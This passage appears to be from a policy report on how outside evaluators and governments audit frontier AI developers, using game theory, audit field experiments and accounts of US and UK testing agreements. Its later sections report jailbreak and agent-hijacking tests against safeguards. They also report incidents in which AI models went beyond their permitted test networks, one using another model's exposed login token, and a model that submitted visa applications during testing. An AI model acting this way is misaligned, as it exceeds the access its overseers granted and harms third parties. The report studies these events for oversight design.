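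The evaluator also has to weigh publishing a harsh finding against keeping its access. Suppose that publishing is worth 3 to it immediately, in credibility and in fulfilling its purpose, and that each future assessment of this developer is worth 1. If a harsh report always ends its access, the evaluator gives up δ/(1 − δ) by publishing, which is more than 3 when its discount factor δ is above 0.75. The developer's promise held only when its own discount factor was at least 0.83. So if the two are equally patient, whenever the developer is patient enough to keep its promise, the evaluator has a reason to soften its findings.

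Softer findings also weaken the developer's promise. The agreement is worth 2 a period to the developer only because readers believe the reports. If readers believe the reports half as much and the value falls to 1, the developer needs a discount factor of at least 0.91 to keep its promise.

An evaluator with formal rights of access still depends on the developer's willing help. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argued that an external auditor can usually expect "only perfunctory cooperation". Employees know that an unfavourable audit will reduce their company's profits, so they justify costs and cover up. He thought internal auditors did better, though not perfectly, because innocent staff want to avoid sharing the blame. Evaluators who work inside a developer may gain some of this advantage, but they do not belong to the company, and its staff may still see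 them as outsiders.

The terms may also move in the developer's favour over time. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied a series of agreements in which one side can commit to the current terms and the other can renege. Every efficient series eventually reaches the efficient, self-enforcing terms that are best for the side that can renege. The prospect of those terms gives that side a reason to behave well early on. If the developer is the side that can renege, an evaluator may have to concede more with each renewal, and outsiders would find it hard to tell such concessions from capture.

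An evaluator with several clients has less reason to soften its findings. Suppose it works with four equally valuable developers and would lose access to one of them by publishing a harsh report. If it softens the report, there is a one-in-four chance that the evaluator is found out and loses access to all four. The expected loss is one developer either way, so it publishes the harsh report for the immediate gain of 3. This result holds only if the other three developers don't also withdraw access because of the harsh report. They might even welcome it, because a clean report from a strict evaluator is worth more.

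A longer contract also helps. At a discount factor of 0.85, the evaluator risks about 5.7 by publishing. If the contract guaranteed the next four assessments whatever the evaluator wrote, it would risk slightly less than 3 and would publish. But the developer could break this guarantee too.

### Raising the cost of breaking a promise

In economics, a hostage is anything of value that a party will lose if it breaks its word. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) treats hostages as a way to support trade between parties that could otherwise exploit each other. In the simplest model in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009), one party decides whether to trust another, which can then honour or abuse that trust. Even if the two never meet again, the second party will honour the trust if it has posted a hostage worth more to it than the gain from abuse.

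A developer could leave a deposit with a third party that it would lose if it refused access guaranteed by the agreement. To secure a single assessment in the example, the deposit would have to exceed 10, or 20 if others notice only half of all breaches. A smaller deposit helps in an ongoing relationship, where a deposit of 4 lowers the necessary discount factor from 0.83 to 0.75.

Raub adds that a deposit that goes to the injured party compensates it, and that willingness to pay one signals reliability, since a developer that expects to break its promise would find the deposit more expensive. His simple model also implies that people would post deposits of any size, which he finds implausible. One reason for a limit is that honest parties can lose a deposit through bad luck or error. If a developer that kept its word still lost its deposit by mistake 5% of the time, a deposit of 20 would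 cost it an average of 1 a period, half of what the agreement is worth to it, and a deposit of 40 would leave it no reason to join.

A hostage can be information instead of money. Raub retells Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can solve the problem by confessing to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail. A similar arrangement for AI would let the evaluator hold an interim report, which it could publish only if the developer cut off its access.

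Hostages fail if their owner does not value them enough or their holder will not use them. *The Hostage Problem*, by Friedman, tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William as security for leaving John's castle alone for a time. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he could have more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to do it. A rich developer would likewise care little about losing a small deposit. An evaluator might hesitate to publish its interim report for fear of frightening other developers, so the agreement should make publication automatic. The third party that holds a deposit also needs watching, because mediators may act strategically, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) warns in a review of commitment devices.

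Publishing an agreement's terms costs less than posting a deposit. If an agreement is secret, only the evaluator can detect and respond to a breach by the developer. Once the terms are public, customers, insurers and the developer's own staff can respond too, provided the terms are specific enough for them to recognise a breach. "Access for ten weeks to every model in internal use" meets that standard better than "meaningful access". A duty to announce each refused request has a similar effect. If these measures raised the share of breaches that others notice from half to all, the necessary discount factor would fall from 0.91 to 0.83. Some developers might stay out because they expect to have good reasons for occasional refusals, so the announcement should include the developer's explanation.

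Developers will sometimes need to change the terms for good reasons, and a procedure for this makes it easier to tell a change from a breach. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal supply agreement in which either side could claim that circumstances had made the terms unfair, and both then had to seek an agreement within 60 days. An access agreement could include a similar clause and require both sides to publish the result.

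Several evaluators acting together can also increase what a developer loses by breaching an agreement. Suppose a developer has agreements with two evaluators, each worth 2 a period, and gains 10 by refusing one of them. If only the refused evaluator leaves, the developer needs a discount factor of at least 0.83 to keep the agreement. If both leave, it needs only 0.71. Levin compares a firm's single commitment to all its employees with separate commitments to each, and finds that a single commitment may increase motivation but is harder to change. Competition between evaluators can have the opposite effect, because a developer that breaks with one can turn to another.

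### Is reputation strong enough?

Even if this arithmetic is right, reputation may not restrain a frontier developer. *Conditional Recall* notes that reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players, and a race among secretive companies provides little of either. Most customers may also never hear of a refused request. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between AI users and developers in which users adjust their trust to past performance, and finds that unsafe conduct can persist or even become dominant when enforcement is weak.

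Some historical evidence supports the sceptic. Williamson recounts how American railroads in the late nineteenth century formed alliances to coordinate their business. Members cheated by misreporting weights and distances, and audits did not stop them. Manufacturers bought shares in one another to inspect the books, but could not be sure the books were accurate. Many of these arrangements ended in mergers. Cartels are an especially hard case because each member profits directly by undercutting the others. A developer that skips an audit to release first gains in much the same way.

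The best reply is that outsiders can compare developers. If one company says that security makes deep access impossible while three rivals with similar secrets allow it, the excuse is hard to believe. Dissatisfied customers can also switch to a rival, which makes a good reputation more valuable. If this raised the value of the agreement from 2 to 5, the necessary discount factor would fall to 0.67.

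Outsiders learn nothing by comparing developers if all of them refuse the same request, and if one refuses and prospers, the others will be more tempted to follow. Evaluators may also avoid comparisons to keep developers willing to take part, as METR did in its pilot. Milgrom, North and Weingast, writing about trade, found that reputation systems have economies of scale and work well with enough traders and trades. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and each completes only a few assessments a year. Outsiders can watch so few developers closely, but they have little conduct to judge them by.

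Whether reputation can sustain an agreement depends mainly on how much a party could gain by breaking it. At a discount factor of 0.9, a party will keep an agreement worth 2 a period if breaking it would gain them no more than 18, or 9 if others notice only half of all breaches. That may be enough for a developer to honor a request for log files or an extra week of testing. But if a finding could delay a major release and lose the developer 100, the agreement would have to be worth at least 11 a period, more than five times as much.

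## Experiments and field studies of audits and disclosure

The calculations in the earlier sections mostly use invented numbers and assume that everyone works out exactly what serves them best. Researchers have tested parts of the theory on factories, village officials, taxpayers and players of a simple disclosure game. In each case they had some way to find out the truth, such as measuring a factory's smoke a second time, but AI evaluators often have no such check.

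### When factories choose and pay their auditors

A company that needs an audit usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose a customer. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, to test what happens when a company no longer chooses its auditor or pays it directly.

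Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required the state's high-pollution plants to file a yearly audit. An audit firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its emissions, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports.

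In practice, plants shopped around for auditors. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to end the scheme, arguing that the regulator never followed up, but failed. The outcome is similar to that in the earlier model of a regulator that cannot commit, where audits expose so few lies that acting on them isn't worthwhile.

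The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put a random half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

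The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers also re-checked a sample of these plants, without having warned the auditors that this could happen.

| Measure | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
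| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and engineers in the share of all readings within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors who made up readings seem to have preferred numbers just under the limit, which complied without looking suspiciously good. A regulator could check AI safety tests for the same pattern and look more closely at results just below a danger threshold. However, a handful of developers would produce too few results for a cluster to stand out.

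Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The false reports therefore came largely from the incentives rather than from a few bad firms. When Duflo and colleagues used the engineers' readings to compare the same firm's errors under the two sets of rules, the estimated effect was in the same direction, but the sample was smaller and the difference could have been due to chance.

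Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when pollution was under 1.5 times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would expose them to a penalty, as deterrence theory implies. The size of the average effect is less certain, because it depends partly on a few extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

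### Which changes made auditors honest

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show whether it matters more who picks the auditor or who pays.

The timing of the accuracy bonus gives the best clue to the effect of any single part of the new rules, because the bonus began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling from season to season, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Plants under the old rules had no such jump. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus made reports more accurate, but they did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

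The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. After engineers unexpectedly re-checked one of an auditor's clients under the old rules, that auditor's reports on plants under those rules became more accurate, presumably because the auditor realised that somebody might be checking those reports too. If so, re-checks can help even when the company still picks and pays the auditor.

Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor who expected no checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. The researchers also argue that re-checks would have little effect without random assignment, because plants would still look for lenient auditors. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still cut corners. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

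Credit ratings offer some evidence about the effect of who pays, apart from other factors. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies rating the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more commercial team that issued the ratings. Neither study was an experiment, but the difference between the two teams suggests that an AI evaluator should separate the staff who negotiate access from those who write the findings.

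### Could the Gujarat rules work for AI evaluators?

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Annual AAL-1 audits of five developers would cost a total of $1.5–3 million a year on Brundage and colleagues' estimates, which is a small sum for these companies. But the fund would remove only part of the pressure on evaluators, because they also depend on developers for access. Gujarat's auditors needed access too, but a plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity under the law.

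This legal threat may be why random assignment did not drive plants away. About 70% of plants under the new rules filed an audit each year, close to the rate among the others. A developer in a voluntary scheme that drew a strict evaluator could decline the audit. Random assignment for AI would therefore need either a law or a prior agreement among several developers that would be hard to leave.

A similar scheme for AI would also need more evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and more of them wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. If only four evaluators can test a frontier model, a developer has a one-in-four chance of being randomly assigned the same one again, and each evaluator knows it will soon be back. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work. These would suit AI, because evaluators take time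 to learn a developer's systems, but they would also give the two sides more time to become comfortable with each other.

Re-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI audits. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two evaluators can get very different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out what it can do. Paying evaluators for agreement would reward the most conventional tests, and an evaluator who found a danger that the second team missed would lose money. A better rule would penalise only missed dangers, because an ability that one team has demonstrated is real even if the other team didn't find it.

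Even with a good rule, re-checking one in five audits would mean only one re-check a year if there were five audits. In Gujarat, re-checks covered a fifth of the readings from about 160 plants. One disagreement is not enough to tell whether an evaluator was lenient or unlucky. The Gujarat approach fits better where an evaluator has to confirm something definite, such as the date of an approval or the amount of computing power in a log, and a second evaluator can look at the same record.

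Duflo and colleagues ran the scheme for only two years and warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Do announced audits deter cheating?

In Gujarat, the auditors changed their behaviour first, and the plants then changed theirs. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the threat of an audit more directly, in an experiment in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, that were about to build roads with money from a government programme. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

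Olken's design guarded against the empty threats that Graetz and colleagues described. During construction, the agency audited one village in each subdistrict where it had made the announcement, mainly to prove it was serious. It later audited all 283 villages.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared each road's estimated cost with the village's accounts. The team had built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears without theft. The team finished measuring before the final audits, so any improvement came mostly from the threat of an audit.

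The engineers could not account for about 28% of road spending in villages without the announcement and 19% in villages with it. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction were eight or nine percentage points, though one was below five, small enough to be due to chance. An audit cost about $335 and reduced the missing money by about $470 per village.

The result supports the theory that a believable promise to audit deters cheating. But almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, so the audits must have exposed too little of the theft or the loss from being caught must have been too small. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but most faults were procedural, such as incomplete receipts or purchases without proper tenders, and hardly any would have supported a prosecution.

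An AI audit that relies on documents and interviews could easily end the same way. It may show that a developer skipped a step in its release procedure, but not whether anyone concealed a bad test result. Such findings are still useful. In Olken's data, villages with better administrative scores from the auditors had less money missing, so poor records were a weak but real sign of theft.

The consequences of being caught also seem to have mattered. The auditors read their results aloud at public village meetings, and missing spending fell most, to about 6%, in villages whose heads were due for re-election within two years. This suggests that publishing audit results will deter an AI developer most when the readers include people who can punish it soon, such as a large customer whose contract is up for renewal.

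Olken compared only two audit rates, 4% and 100%. He suspected that a rate of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit, as the theory of random audits would suggest, but he did not test this. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) provides some evidence about different audit rates from Denmark, where taxpayers received letters threatening an audit. The letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report, and the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher chance of an audit.

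Danish taxpayers did not treat the letters as empty threats. But letters sent in one year cannot show how people would react if the tax agency repeatedly failed to carry out the audits it threatened. Frontier developers would be harder to bluff than individual taxpayers. There are only a few of them, each knows whether its last audit took place, and their lawyers can use the regulator's budget to judge whether it can carry out its audits.

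The Danish study also found that people who had just been audited reported substantially more income the next year. The researchers conclude that the audit raised their estimate of the chance of being caught. The Danish audits were thorough, and a shallow audit may not deter, because a developer that sees it miss a serious fault learns that it can hide the next one.

Neither study offered people a lower penalty for admitting a fault in advance, so neither tested Kaplow and Shavell's discount for confession. Much of the case for voluntary reporting by developers depends on that discount.

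### Cheating where nobody else has a record

The Danish study *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* began with thorough audits of a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that employers, banks and other third parties report directly to the tax agency, and 37% for self-reported income. Since third parties report about 95% of all income, these figures imply that overall evasion was only about 2%, most of it in self-reported income.

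The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), attributes the low overall rate of evasion more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance. This fits the theory, in which lying brings no benefit if the authority is sure to detect it. It also suggests that a regulator might learn more by collecting a second record than by auditing the first more closely.

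Other parties also hold records of some facts about AI developers. A cloud provider knows roughly how much computing power a developer rented, and customers know about failures that affected them. But a developer that owns its data centres may have the only record of its training runs, and customers cannot see which safety tests a developer abandoned or how its staff use an unreleased model. Facts that only the developer records resemble income that only the taxpayer reports, and they are often the ones an evaluator most needs. An embedded evaluator could create a second record by keeping its own notes of tests as the developer's staff run them.

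People also move their cheating to whatever is hardest to check. In the Javanese villages, almost all of the missing money came from inflated quantities rather than inflated prices. Anyone can ask a supplier the price of sand, but measuring how much sand lies under a road takes an engineer. Officials also gave more jobs to their families when they expected an audit, and the auditors did not examine hiring. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. Across all villages, about 30% of households had such work.

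Olken's evidence that jobs for relatives replaced theft is only suggestive, because relatives might also have been the most reliable workers. In AI, audits that covered only public releases could similarly lead developers to keep their riskiest models for internal use.

Olken also tested whether villagers could prevent theft. He sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, which increased attendance by about 40%. The invitations cut missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and the overall effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Workers had a personal interest in their wages, while everyone shared the benefit of a better road and could leave the checking to someone else. Members of the public who read AI safety reports are mostly in the same position as the road users, since they share the benefit of safer AI and can leave the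 checking to others.

Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, which reduced missing spending when schools handed them out but not when neighbourhood heads did. The forms that neighbourhood heads handed out came back with better ratings, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had probably given them to people who supported the project. An evaluator runs the same risk if it lets a developer choose which employees to interview, so the evaluator should pick the names from the staff list.

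### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Milgrom's argument that hiding bad results is pointless depends on the audience assuming the worst about anything missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a simple game where a sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver had to respond.

Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. Senders withheld bad information partly because they expected this lack of suspicion, and their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average.

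The earlier example, with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, shows how much a few trusting readers can matter. Suppose disclosure is free and developers scoring below a cut-off t stay silent. A share n of readers assume a silent developer has the average score of 50, while the rest correctly estimate the average among silent developers, which is t/2. At the cut-off, a developer's score equals the average of these estimates, so t = 50n + (1 − n) × t/2, which gives t = 100n/(1 + n).

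About one developer in six stays silent if a fifth of readers are trusting, and one in three does if half are. In the second case, the trusting readers estimate the silent developers' average at 50, when it is about 17. This happens without any developer lying or needing an excuse such as a trade secret or an unfinished test.

Readers of AI audits may be more suspicious than the receivers in this game. Insurers, journalists and large customers have more at stake and only a few developers to watch. But they rarely get the feedback that the receivers needed, because a withheld evaluation usually stays secret, so readers who trusted a silent developer may never find out that they were wrong.

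Announcing each refused request would therefore help trusting readers most, because they would otherwise not think to ask what was missing.

In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the sample filed no audit in a given year, despite legal penalties. Some had closed, some had changed their products, and some disputed that the rules applied to them. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were less likely to file. As in Dye's model, the regulator faced a mix of plants with innocent reasons for not filing and plants with something to hide, although it could order a plant that filed nothing to close.

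## Testing agreements between AI developers and governments

The government institutes that test frontier models have mostly worked under voluntary agreements, without the legal threats that Gujarat's regulator could make. The public knows about these agreements largely from press releases and the companies' own accounts. A later section covers the laws that compel access.

### The American agreements

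In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release and work with them on reducing risks. It also planned to work on feedback to the companies with its UK counterpart, which had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute.

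Altman welcomed the agreement partly because he wanted such testing to happen at the national level, as SC Media reported. California was then debating its own AI safety bill, so companies may also have hoped that federal testing would make state rules look unnecessary.

The institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The agreements continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

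The trade publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) instead describes the agreements with those three companies as renegotiated. The official wording allows either reading, so outsiders cannot be sure whose terms changed or how.

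NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description of these agreements. CAISI can test models before and after release, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government national security specialists, gives regular feedback. CAISI can also test in classified environments.

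NIST lists the purposes of these testing agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. Informing the public is not among them, so the agreements could work as intended even if customers and insurers learned nothing from them.

The government has also bargained over how long it can review a model. In May 2026 Politico published a draft executive order proposing a 90-day review of the most powerful models. The version Trump signed in June allows 30 days, according to PPC Land (2026), which quotes a consultant as saying that industry pushback had delayed the signing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order. Thirty days is about as long as the EU's code of practice suggests for an evaluation, and long enough for an AAL-1 audit at most.

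### What the access produced

In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes two joint projects. The first concerned ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's team studied an early version and later attacked the released one. They found two new vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

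CAISI first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

The second project began in May 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, "helpful-only" models, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users for misuse. It also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the testers could examine the others separately.

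The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards on many requests. They filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some of its classifiers further. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

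This is good evidence that government testers can find faults a developer missed, and that the developer will fix them. But OpenAI wrote the account and chose the examples. Both projects also concerned security flaws that OpenAI had strong reason to fix and could fix without withdrawing a product, so in terms of the earlier theory, it had little to gain by refusing. A finding that a model should not be released at all would better test the relationship, but OpenAI's account includes no such finding.

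The institute had deep access to the safeguards, but OpenAI does not mention access to model weights, output probabilities or fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues would therefore class the institute's access to the models themselves as black-box, although it received much more information than black-box testers usually do.

The terms of testing came into question after an evaluation of hacking ability that the UK institute began on 25 July 2026. The institute turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking and allowed models to use the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported 19 incidents in which models from two companies went beyond the simulated networks they had permission to attack. Two of these involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case used a login token that another company's model had left exposed online. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within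 about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

OpenAI praised the institute's handling of the incident and said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how testers notify it of incidents. These may be sensible precautions, but they also mean that a developer can reconsider, on its own initiative, the kind of access that makes government testing worthwhile.

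### What is public about the terms

The table sets out what the announcements and OpenAI's two accounts disclose.

| | Memorandums of August 2024 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | CAISI agreements of May 2026 (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI) | UK institute's work with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Major new models, before and after release | Before and after release | Continuous from May to August 2025, across two releases |
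| Depth of access | Not announced | Often models with weaker or no safeguards | "Helpful-only" models, safeguard prototypes, monitors' reasoning, internal policies |
| Classified work | Not announced | Possible | Not mentioned |
| Publication of results | Not announced | Not announced | No rule given, though the institute published an account of the July 2026 incident |
| Duration and termination | Not announced | Not announced | Not mentioned |

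Outsiders know least about the terms most likely to cause a dispute. They cannot tell whether a developer may block a critical report, how much notice it must give before leaving an agreement, or whether it must submit every major model. NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with AI. This is reasonable, but if a term is too flexible, almost nothing a party does would breach it.

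The 40 evaluations are also hard to interpret without a list of the models tested. If CAISI did not test an important release, outsiders would probably assume it had done so and kept the results private.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text is public, unlike the detailed terms of CAISI's agreements. The two sets of companies only partly overlap. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but do not appear in CAISI's 2024 or 2026 announcements, and Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign the Accord.

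Each company committed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
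3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The company decides what its controls should do, and the auditor assesses whether they do it. A weak control that works as designed could therefore pass. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to send them to the government or publish them.

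The Accord also lets each company choose its auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Presumably each company will pay the auditor it picks, as Gujarat's plants did when their auditors were filing false reports. AI companies care more about their reputations than textile plants do, and their auditors would have more to lose from a scandal. But Gujarat's regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate, and the Accord's four layers give no one a similar power.

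The Accord has no legal force, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The signatories say they will carry out the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. The closest the text comes to a threat is their acceptance that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

### What has happened since

The administration set up a Super Intelligence Task Force. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that its first action was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it at once. The task force was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

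The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that runs to mid-February 2027. According to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed and names SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet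 to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The dates make the promise easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. However, Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing a deadline and no deadline for finishing an audit. The parties also have not defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover.

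Oddly, the companies must also hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but it would then be checking its own work. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so six companies looking for an auditor in the same month may settle for whoever is available. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" may also let a company count an evaluator it already works with, which would meet the deadline without adding scrutiny.

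### What either side loses by leaving

No published term penalises a developer for leaving a CAISI agreement. A developer that left would lose expert testing of the kind that exposed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, along with some goodwill at CAISI, which the commerce secretary has made the industry's main point of contact on AI testing. The government is also a large customer and can propose new rules, so its goodwill may matter much more to developers than a private evaluator's.

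The earlier example shows why this matters when terms are secret. In that example, a developer gained 10 by refusing access once, and the agreement was worth 2 to it in each period. Suppose half of that 2 came from customers' trust and half from the government's goodwill. If customers never hear of the refusal, the developer risks only 1 a period, and it needs a discount factor of at least 0.91, instead of 0.83, to keep its promise. But if the government's goodwill were worth 5 a period, a discount factor of 0.67 would be enough even if nobody else found out.

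A government can therefore hold a developer to a secret agreement in a way that a small non-profit cannot, but only if it wants to, and its priorities change. PPC Land describes the June 2026 order as reviving a safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. A developer that expects another reversal has less reason to put effort into the relationship. The UK institute also has less to offer American companies, and reports that it was excluded from testing Claude Mythos 5.1 (covered in a later section) suggest that its access is not secure.

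If an agreement ended, the government would lose access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, but it could still test any model on the market. CAISI examined the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, which anyone can download, and concluded that it lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW. Because DeepSeek is a foreign rival and CAISI had no future access to protect, this finding is weak evidence of how frank CAISI would be about an American developer.

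Leaving the Accord would be more noticeable, because the six signatories are publicly known and a withdrawal would probably make the news. But a company has little reason to withdraw when it can stay in and do the minimum. The outside auditor might notice this, but it would report to the company's own board.

### What a public body can keep secret

A private evaluator protects a developer's information by contract, but a court can order the evaluator to hand over its files. A government can classify information, which makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. American freedom-of-information law exempts classified material and trade secrets from release. A developer may therefore show a government institute information it would not show a private evaluator.

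Classified testing also allows better tests. Staff with security clearance can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons or hacking tools that most private evaluators lack. If the tests run on government computers, the developer probably never sees the questions and cannot train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. Private evaluators often lack this protection.

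A government evaluator is poorly placed to keep a developer's secrets from other agencies. Evaluators from several agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, and some of those agencies may buy from the developer, investigate it or advise on rules for it. A private evaluator can promise not to volunteer its findings to them, so the ratchet effect is likely to be stronger with CAISI.

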